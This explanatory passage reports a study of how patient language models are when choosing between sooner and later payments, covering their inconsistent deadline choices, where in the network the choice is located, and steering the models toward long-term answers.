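The first test was a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure patience, which asks people to choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Language models' answers implied a k below 0.005, between a third and an eighth of the typical figure for people. With a k of 0.004, Nadia would value £100 in sixty days at about £80.60, so she would wait for it even on 1 June.

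But the models weren't consistently patient. When they reasoned step by step before answering, the 4-billion-parameter model became less patient, while an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

The researchers also asked the smaller model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions, they told it to judge the outcome by a deadline between one and five years away. Only the six-month payment could arrive by then, so it was the sensible choice. The model chose the ten-year payment about half the time. Its answer depended mainly on which option was presented first, and changing the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

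Most of the other 29 models tested also failed to choose consistently. A few of the most capable, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the payment that could arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases. Smaller Claude models did too, but they seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

These failures make the low k hard to interpret. Someone who often picks a larger payment that will arrive too late isn't showing patience. The model also has no evident use for the money, so its answers may reflect what people write about sensible saving more than any preference of its own.

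The researchers used several methods to locate where in the model the choice is made. In one, they copied internal activity from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the answer changed. The methods identified the same group of components in the upper half of the network. Using the activity in one layer, a simple classifier distinguished with 99.2% accuracy whether the model was processing a short-term or a long-term option.

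Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried to change the model's preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a method called *steering*. At its strongest, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended answers, the model wrote less about immediate problems and more about strategy.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Steering might have made the model give later rewards more weight, or only made it more likely to use words about the long term. Repeating the deadline test during steering would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that had really become more patient should still turn down a payment that arrives too late. The quality of the model's writing also began to fall when the researchers made the added pattern slightly stronger than in their best result, which limited how far they could steer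 it.
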